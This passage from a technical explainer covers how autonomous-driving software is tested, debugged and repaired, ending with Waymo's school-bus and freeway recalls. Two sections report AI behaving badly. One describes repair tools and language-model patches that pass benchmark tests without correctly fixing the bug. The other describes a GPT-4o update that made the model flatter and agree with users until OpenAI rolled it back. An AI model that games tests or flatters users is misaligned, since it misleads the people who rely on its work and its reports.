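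The researchers patched four of the 15 causes and the failures disappeared, which is good evidence that they had found real defects. The other 11 diagnoses rest on their manual analysis.

The researchers do not report how many failures the simulator caused, but one of the patched cases suggests there may have been some. The planner did not change lanes because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 m apart, just over its limit of 3.8 m. But the map gave the lane width as 3.5 m, so the centres of adjoining lanes should have been 3.5 m apart. Developers usually make such maps by converting the simulator's own maps, so the map may have been wrong as well as the limit.

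Companies can't always run such searches. Practitioners quoted in *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a similar tool promising, but many of their own scenarios replay recorded drives and can't be freely altered.

### Failures that come from the simulator

Simulators contain approximations and bugs of their own. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Across three lane-keeping systems, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the other simulators. When the search ran each test in two simulators and favoured tests that failed in both, the share rose to 70%.

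A fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one agree on even fewer failures. The simple kind gives the driving software the exact position of everything and moves the car using basic geometry. The detailed kind models the car's physics and, in some cases, its sensors. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds with two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly because the car passed both tests. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so fewer than one in ten of the failures seen in either simulator appeared in both. The paper states that the simple simulators mainly missed failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

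SimFusion therefore learns in which scenarios the simple and detailed simulators are likely to agree, and runs those in the simple simulator and the rest in the detailed one. The table gives the average number of failures per run that were confirmed in the detailed simulator. Within each row, all three methods had the same amount of time.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
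|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 44 |

In the cutting-in scenario, about 3,700 tests in the simple simulator produced no confirmed failures. A team with only that simulator could have concluded that the car handled the manoeuvre safely. SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed.

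The table counts failing scenarios, many of them probably similar, and Sorokin and colleagues did not trace them to defects in the code. The detailed simulator may also not represent real roads accurately.

### Crashes no driver could avoid

An optimiser scored on collisions may make another vehicle ram the car under test. *AuthSim* (2025) calls such tests meaningless because they don't help developers improve the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns of false rejection, in which a car fails a test beyond its physical abilities, and of false acceptance, in which a bad car passes because the pass mark is too lenient.

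Researchers try to filter out impossible tests by working out whether the car could have avoided the crash. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places an obstacle in the car's path with different amounts of notice. With half a second's notice, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of cases from one dataset and 28% from another. With more notice, braking would have been enough in every case.

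In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used two language models to design dangerous scenarios, and 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. By that measure, 40% of collisions were avoidable in one set-up and 80% in the other. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves and tested only the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator, so the figures give little information about commercial cars.

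The result also depends on which model of competent driving researchers compare the car with. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used three such models to assess its collisions, one of them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In 73.8% of collisions, the tested car was responsible under all three models. In 2.2%, a driver following any of the three could not have prevented the crash. For the remaining 24%, the finding differed between models.

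In a user study for *AutoMT* (2025), which applies metamorphic tests to driving systems, people rejected about a third of the violations that the tool flagged. In one rejected case, a car kept its speed when the tool added snow to the scene.

Some newer simulators use AI to generate traffic and camera images, and may not produce the scene the tester requested. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one such simulator only partly fulfilled 56 of 360 requests. They recommend removing duplicates, invalid scenarios and simulator artefacts before counting failures.

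### How many miles are enough

Road tests need no simulator, but serious failures are so rare that the distances become enormous. Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is

e^(−λn)

If this probability is below 5%, a clean record is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than λ. Setting it to exactly 5% gives

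λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so λ ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that a car fails less than once per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million failure-free miles. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Based on an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show with reasonable reliability that it was 20% safer, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles.

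Butler and Finelli made the same kind of argument about life-critical software in the early 1990s. A common target for aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving that a system meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years of continuous running on 10,000 computers.

All these figures assume that the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles but receives new software every 10 million miles. Even if the current version has never failed, its record alone gives an upper bound of 30 failures per 100 million miles. The earlier miles are still some evidence of safety, because most of the code is unchanged, but developers have to show that the change could not have made the car less safe. A one-line change to the size of a variable could introduce the overflow bug. Moving to new roads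 also weakens the inference, since miles on city streets provide little evidence about motorway construction zones.

### Getting more from each mile

Importance sampling reduces the burden by making rare events common in simulation and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in one such case in a thousand. Ordinary driving would produce one failure per 100 million miles. A simulator can instead run the event 10,000 times and observe about 10 failures, which gives a rate of

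(10 / 10,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 per 100 million miles

More generally, testers weight each simulated run by p/q, where p is its probability in real traffic and q its probability in the test. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they could speed up safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 by training the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. The method needs a good estimate of p. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester assumes, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any event that nobody included in the simulation.

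Engineers can also use simulated traffic to estimate a system's crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that the planning module of Autoware Universe crashes about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The module received perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not contribute to the crashes. How far the estimate applies to real roads depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

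In shadow testing, new software runs in a car that a person drives. It receives the live sensor data and computes what it would do but can't control the car. Engineers then study the moments when its choice differed from the driver's. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day would cover 300 million miles in ten days without exposing anyone to the new software's mistakes.

Shadow testing can reveal faults that don't show up in a car's own logs. The lane controller with the misplaced camera records perfect lane keeping when it steers. But when it runs without steering while a person drives in the middle of the lane, it keeps issuing commands to steer right, and the constant disagreement exposes the offset. Shadow testing would probably miss a controller whose delay makes the car swing from side to side, because the swings build up only when the software is steering. Engineers also can't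 observe what would have followed a different decision, such as how the traffic behind would have reacted if the software had braked a second earlier than the driver.

### What the large fleets have shown

Some fleets have now driven the distances that seemed impractical in 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

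Road driving has produced plenty of evidence about common kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark, and the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

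*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports a similar result for insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, they had 86% and 90% fewer. Waymo staff helped write this study too, but the independent IIHS comparison described earlier also found fewer crashes.

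Waymo's driving record is still too short to show whether its death rate is lower than the US average. Road crashes in the US kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. Even if Waymo's first 200 million miles had passed without a death, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its rate at 1.5 per 100 million.

A low crash rate is also weak evidence about faults with rare triggers. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each arising once per 100 million miles on average. A fleet that drives 200 million miles has a 13.5% chance (e^(−2)) of never encountering a given kind, so about 135 of the 1,000 would remain untested. Although each kind is very rare, together they arise once every 100,000 miles on average, a pattern Koopman calls the heavy tail.

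A few encounters with a situation are also too few to show that the cars handle it reliably. Suppose police officers override the traffic lights once per million miles, and the fleet has met them 200 times. Even if the cars obeyed every time, their true failure rate in such encounters could be up to about 1.5%. If only 20 of those encounters involved the current software, the bound rises to about 14%. Engineers therefore need to test the current software's response to officers' signals repeatedly.

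### What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards for vehicles mostly require manufacturers to provide a structured argument backed by evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, including coding errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the intended function is inadequate, as with the wet-road car. It requires developers to search for dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 34502 describes how to organise tests by scenario, and Kim and colleagues drew on it for the movements of the other vehicle in their Apollo tests. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a written argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

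Governments differ in how much they check in advance. Under EU rules from 2022, an authority must approve a fully automated vehicle before it goes on sale. It examines the manufacturer's safety management, runs its own tests and assesses whether any simulator used as evidence is credible. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model of a competent, careful driver to help separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver.

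In the United States, federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment.

Aviation regulators accept that testing can't establish extremely low failure rates for software. They generally rely on a standard called DO-178C, under which developers trace every requirement to code and tests. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These checks should expose many coding errors, but not errors in the requirements themselves.

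No standard removes the need to judge when the evidence is sufficient. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed used measures including collisions, scenario coverage and interventions by safety drivers, but still found it hard to tell whether their evidence was comprehensive and convincing enough.

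## Removing a fault and checking that the repair works

After a failed test or a crash, engineers know that the system has a fault but usually not where it is. Shaw and colleagues divide the work that follows into locating the fault, explaining how it caused the failure and repairing it. They found that researchers studying driving systems have paid much less attention to this work than to testing.

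### From a failure to a released repair

Suppose a tester reports that the car with the overflow bug drove into an obstacle without braking. Engineers first reproduce the failure in a simulator or on a test track, and then simplify the test. In delta debugging, they repeat the failed test with parts of the input removed and keep each smaller version that still fails. If the car still doesn't brake at 20 m/s without the rain, the other traffic and the bend in the road, they can stop investigating those conditions. Trying other speeds then shows that the failure begins just above 18.1 m/s, which points to the overflow.

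The programmer replaces the 16-bit variable with a 32-bit one. The failed test should now pass, and the engineers keep it as a regression test, which they run after every later change. They also rerun the older tests in case the repair has broken something else.

Many repeat runs are needed to check the repair of a failure that occurs only sometimes. If a car failed in 10% of runs before a repair that had no effect, it would still have an almost 5% chance of completing the next 29 runs without failing (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

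Companies usually install new software on a few machines first and keep the old version in case they need to return to it, which is called a rollback. This staged release limits how many machines a bad update reaches, but it is a weak test for rare faults. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. If 5% of such a fleet ran an update for a week, those vehicles would drive about 100,000 miles. A fault that appears on average once every 100,000 miles would have a 37% chance of not appearing during that week.

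### Finding the cause by re-running a crash

ROCAS, which Shiwei Feng and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for the cause of a simulated crash by changing both the physical scene and the software's settings, and rerunning the simulation after each change.

Suppose a car clips a parked lorry while a cyclist rides ahead and a van approaches. The crash still happens without the cyclist or the van, but not when the lorry stands half a metre further away, so the lorry is the trigger. ROCAS then compares what each module did in the crash and in a similar run that ended safely. If the perception software located the lorry correctly both times but the planner chose a path too close to it, ROCAS next searches the planner's settings. Raising the minimum side clearance from 0.1 m to 0.5 m might prevent the crash.

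Feng and colleagues tried the method on 12 categories of accident and reported that it narrowed the search and identified the setting responsible. It is designed to find wrong settings, so it is less suited to mistakes in the algorithm itself. In any search of this kind, a change can also prevent a crash but be unrelated to its cause. For example, halving the car's speed would prevent most crashes. Someone still has to explain how the suspect setting led to the crash under investigation.

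### Finding the cause from a recording

Re-running a crash requires a simulation that reproduces it. Seegers and colleagues, who worked with Volvo's driverless trucks, wanted a method that needs only the records of an incident, which are often a brief ticket and several gigabytes of data. The time on the ticket may be several minutes late because somebody wrote it after the truck had stopped, and the reporter's guess about the cause may be wrong.

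The system separates the symptoms on the ticket from the reporter's theory of the cause. It searches the logs for the last normal moment and the first error, picks out unusual signals in between, and condenses them into a timeline. Four AI analysts, all running on the same language model, then work separately. One builds a fault tree of possible causes, another looks for alternative explanations, a third traces the code, and the fourth checks recent changes. Only a fifth analyst receives the reporter's theory, and it looks for evidence for and against it. The system ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reach it independently.

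Seegers and colleagues compared this system with a single AI agent that had the same model and tools, on 12 past incidents whose repairs they knew.

| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function in the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

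The researchers acknowledge that, with so few incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance. Finding where to make the repair was also easier than explaining the failure. In three incidents the system named a file or module that the real repair had changed, but neither of the two experts accepted any of its explanations.

One incident shows why the explanation matters. A truck driving under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp with a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. The real fault was in another part of the software, which searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed. When the truck went slightly too fast, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge. All three of the single agent's explanations also blamed the speed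 control. The larger system found the real fault but ranked it third, because only one analyst had identified it.

If a programmer had believed the reporter, they might have steadied the speed control, and the truck might then have passed the same test. But the terrain search would still have switched off whenever something else, such as a steep slope, made the truck go too fast.

### Which remedy removes which fault

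| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the code | Coding errors, including latent ones | A wrong specification |
| Rewrite the rule or reward | Misspecification | Coding errors, and anything a model learned from the old reward |
| Retrain the model | Behaviour learned from a reward or training program that engineers have since corrected | A reward or program that is still wrong |
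| Add a run-time guard | Nothing | The fault, which the guard contains if it acts in time |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Nothing | The fault, which does no harm while the system avoids its trigger |

Correcting a reward does not change a model that has already been trained. The traffic policy that held cars on the ramp because it was rewarded for mean velocity would keep holding them until someone retrained it to reduce commute time. Claude's sampling bugs required no retraining, because the model's parameters were sound and Anthropic had to repair only the code that ran them.

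Narrowing the operational design domain, which NHTSA lists as Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads, changes the standard the system must meet but not the system itself. If a car that brakes too late on wet roads is restricted to dry ones, it will still brake too late when rain starts during a trip.

### Run-time guards

A run-time guard is a small program that monitors a complicated controller and hands control to a simpler one while the vehicle can still recover. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 under the name Simplex. Engineers can prove that the vehicle stays safe even if they can't prove anything about the complicated controller, provided the guard switches early enough and the simple controller works.

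For the braking car, the simple controller could apply the brakes fully. If the guard checks the gap every T seconds, it has to allow for the distance the car covers before the next check, so it takes over when the gap is no more than

v²/2a + vT

At 20 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, that is 50 + 2 = 52 m. The guard would stop the car that has the overflow bug if the guard's own arithmetic doesn't overflow. It would also stop the car that misreads its speed as km/h if the guard reads the speed correctly.

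The guard protects the car on a wet road only because its designer assumed a braking deceleration of 4 m/s². With the specification's figure of 8 m/s², it would take over at 27 m, which is too late in the rain. But the lower figure makes the guard take over earlier than necessary on dry roads, so its designer, like the designer of the original rule, has to decide how to account for rain.

The simple controller also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but it may not be in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, and a drone can't safely stop its motors in flight. The corrected 737 MAX software has an unusually easy fallback, which is to switch MCAS off when the two sensors disagree.

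Guards can have latent bugs too, as another of the Volvo incidents shows. During a test, a truck on a ramp began to tip out its load while the trailer was tilted, and a guard that checked the roll angle correctly stopped it. Someone then restarted the truck remotely, and it finished tipping with the trailer at the same tilt. Seegers and colleagues explain that the restarted task created a new guard, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished tipping before then.

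### Patches that pass the tests

Software can also write repairs. In a common approach to automated program repair, a tool finds suspicious lines, generates many possible changes to them and keeps one that passes all the tests. The tests work like a proxy reward, and the tool may find a change that passes them without doing what the programmer wanted.

For example, the braking program could have two tests at 20 m/s, which require it to brake when the gap is 20 m and not when the gap is 30 m. The overflow makes it fail the first test. A repair tool could limit the speed to 18.1 m/s before squaring it, so that the result always fits. The program would then calculate a braking distance of 20.5 m at any higher speed, so it would pass both tests. But the car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it would still hit the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

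GenProg, an influential early tool, shows how common such patches can be. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting part of the program, and some failed the tests once Qi's team corrected errors in how GenProg's developers had run them.

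Language models write much better patches, but some still pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) checked patches that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. They found that 7.8% failed tests that the projects' developers had written but the benchmark did not run. Almost 30% of the patches that passed the benchmark behaved differently from the developers' repair. A bug can have several good repairs, but the researchers judged more than a quarter of those differing patches to be definitely wrong.

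Repair tools for vehicles have had some success when they work from explicit rules. PGPatch, from the group behind PGFuzz, repairs drone autopilots using the same kind of temporal-logic formulas. Its developers reported in 2022 that it fixed 258 of 297 bugs. Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues repaired the rules that decide which command takes priority when driving features such as emergency braking and lane keeping conflict. They reported in 2020 that it took under 16 hours to resolve the conflicts they had found in two industrial systems. Both tools depend on the requirements people give them. Shaw and colleagues also warn that a patch can fit its tests too closely and cause new failures in other scenarios.

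### Repairs to learned models

A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually train it further on examples it got wrong or change a small number of its parameters directly. Jeongju Sohn and colleagues developed Arachne, a tool that changes the parameters directly. On average, its patches corrected 61% of new examples of the targeted mistake.

Changing parameters can also damage other behaviour, because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 100 of 1,000 test scenes before a repair and on 80 afterwards. The overall score would be the same whether the repair corrected 20 scenes and left the rest alone, or corrected 50 and broke 30 that used to work. Researchers call such new mistakes negative flips. In 2021, Yuqing Xie and colleagues found negative flips throughout a standard set of language tasks when they replaced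 one model with a better one. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions scene by scene, especially since a few new mistakes may matter more than all the corrections.

OpenAI rolled back a model for this kind of damage in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The model had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial on a small share of users, but the trial could hardly have caught the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

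### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's cars already had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. Waymo wrote in its recall filing with NHTSA that, after this change, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. On this account, the priority rule was a latent fault that did no harm until the new predictions triggered it.

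The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove round the front of a bus near children getting off. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release an urgent update outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

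Waymo did not explain in the filing why it chose a new update over a rollback. Restoring the pre-August software would probably have stopped the behaviour sooner, but it would have left the priority rule in place for the next change to the predictions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. A week later, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested.

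Violations continued into 2026, and the best-documented one appears to have had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the priority rule would not have prevented this, because the car stayed still until it received that answer. Investigators have yet to determine the probable cause, and it isn't clear why the car sent the query.

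On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case.

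The public record doesn't show how many of the later violations came from the original rule, from a failure to recognise the bus's signals or from mistakes by remote workers. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as wanting to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

### Waymo's freeway repair

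Waymo twice restricted and then resumed freeway driving in 2026 before California banned it. The table takes its earlier dates from Waymo's June filing with NHTSA, as amended in July, and its later dates from Rivers and The Straits Times.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
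| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
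| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet |

The June update changed several things at once. Waymo wrote that the software would recognise construction zones better, give them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one.

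California banned Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways after two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. It said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones in May, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

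Waymo says the closed-lane fault arises in unusual circumstances and emphasises that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway service in its other markets too, though it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The suspension is the remedy for now, and it contains the fault but does not remove it.

Outsiders can't tell why the June repair was not enough. Waymo left the cause field blank in the June filing and wrote elsewhere in it that the cars had given other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Those faults need different repairs, because changing the priority of closures has no effect if a car doesn't recognise them. The autumn incidents may have come from a fault that the update missed or from kinds of closure that it didn't cover.

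It isn't clear whether the update reduced the problem. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, compared with 11 incidents over about six weeks in the autumn, but Waymo has not published its cars' freeway mileage for either period. It also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Replaying the closures from April, May and November would show only that the cars now handle those closures. Waymo will also need to test the cars with arrangements of signs, cones and police vehicles that its engineers did not use when designing the repair.
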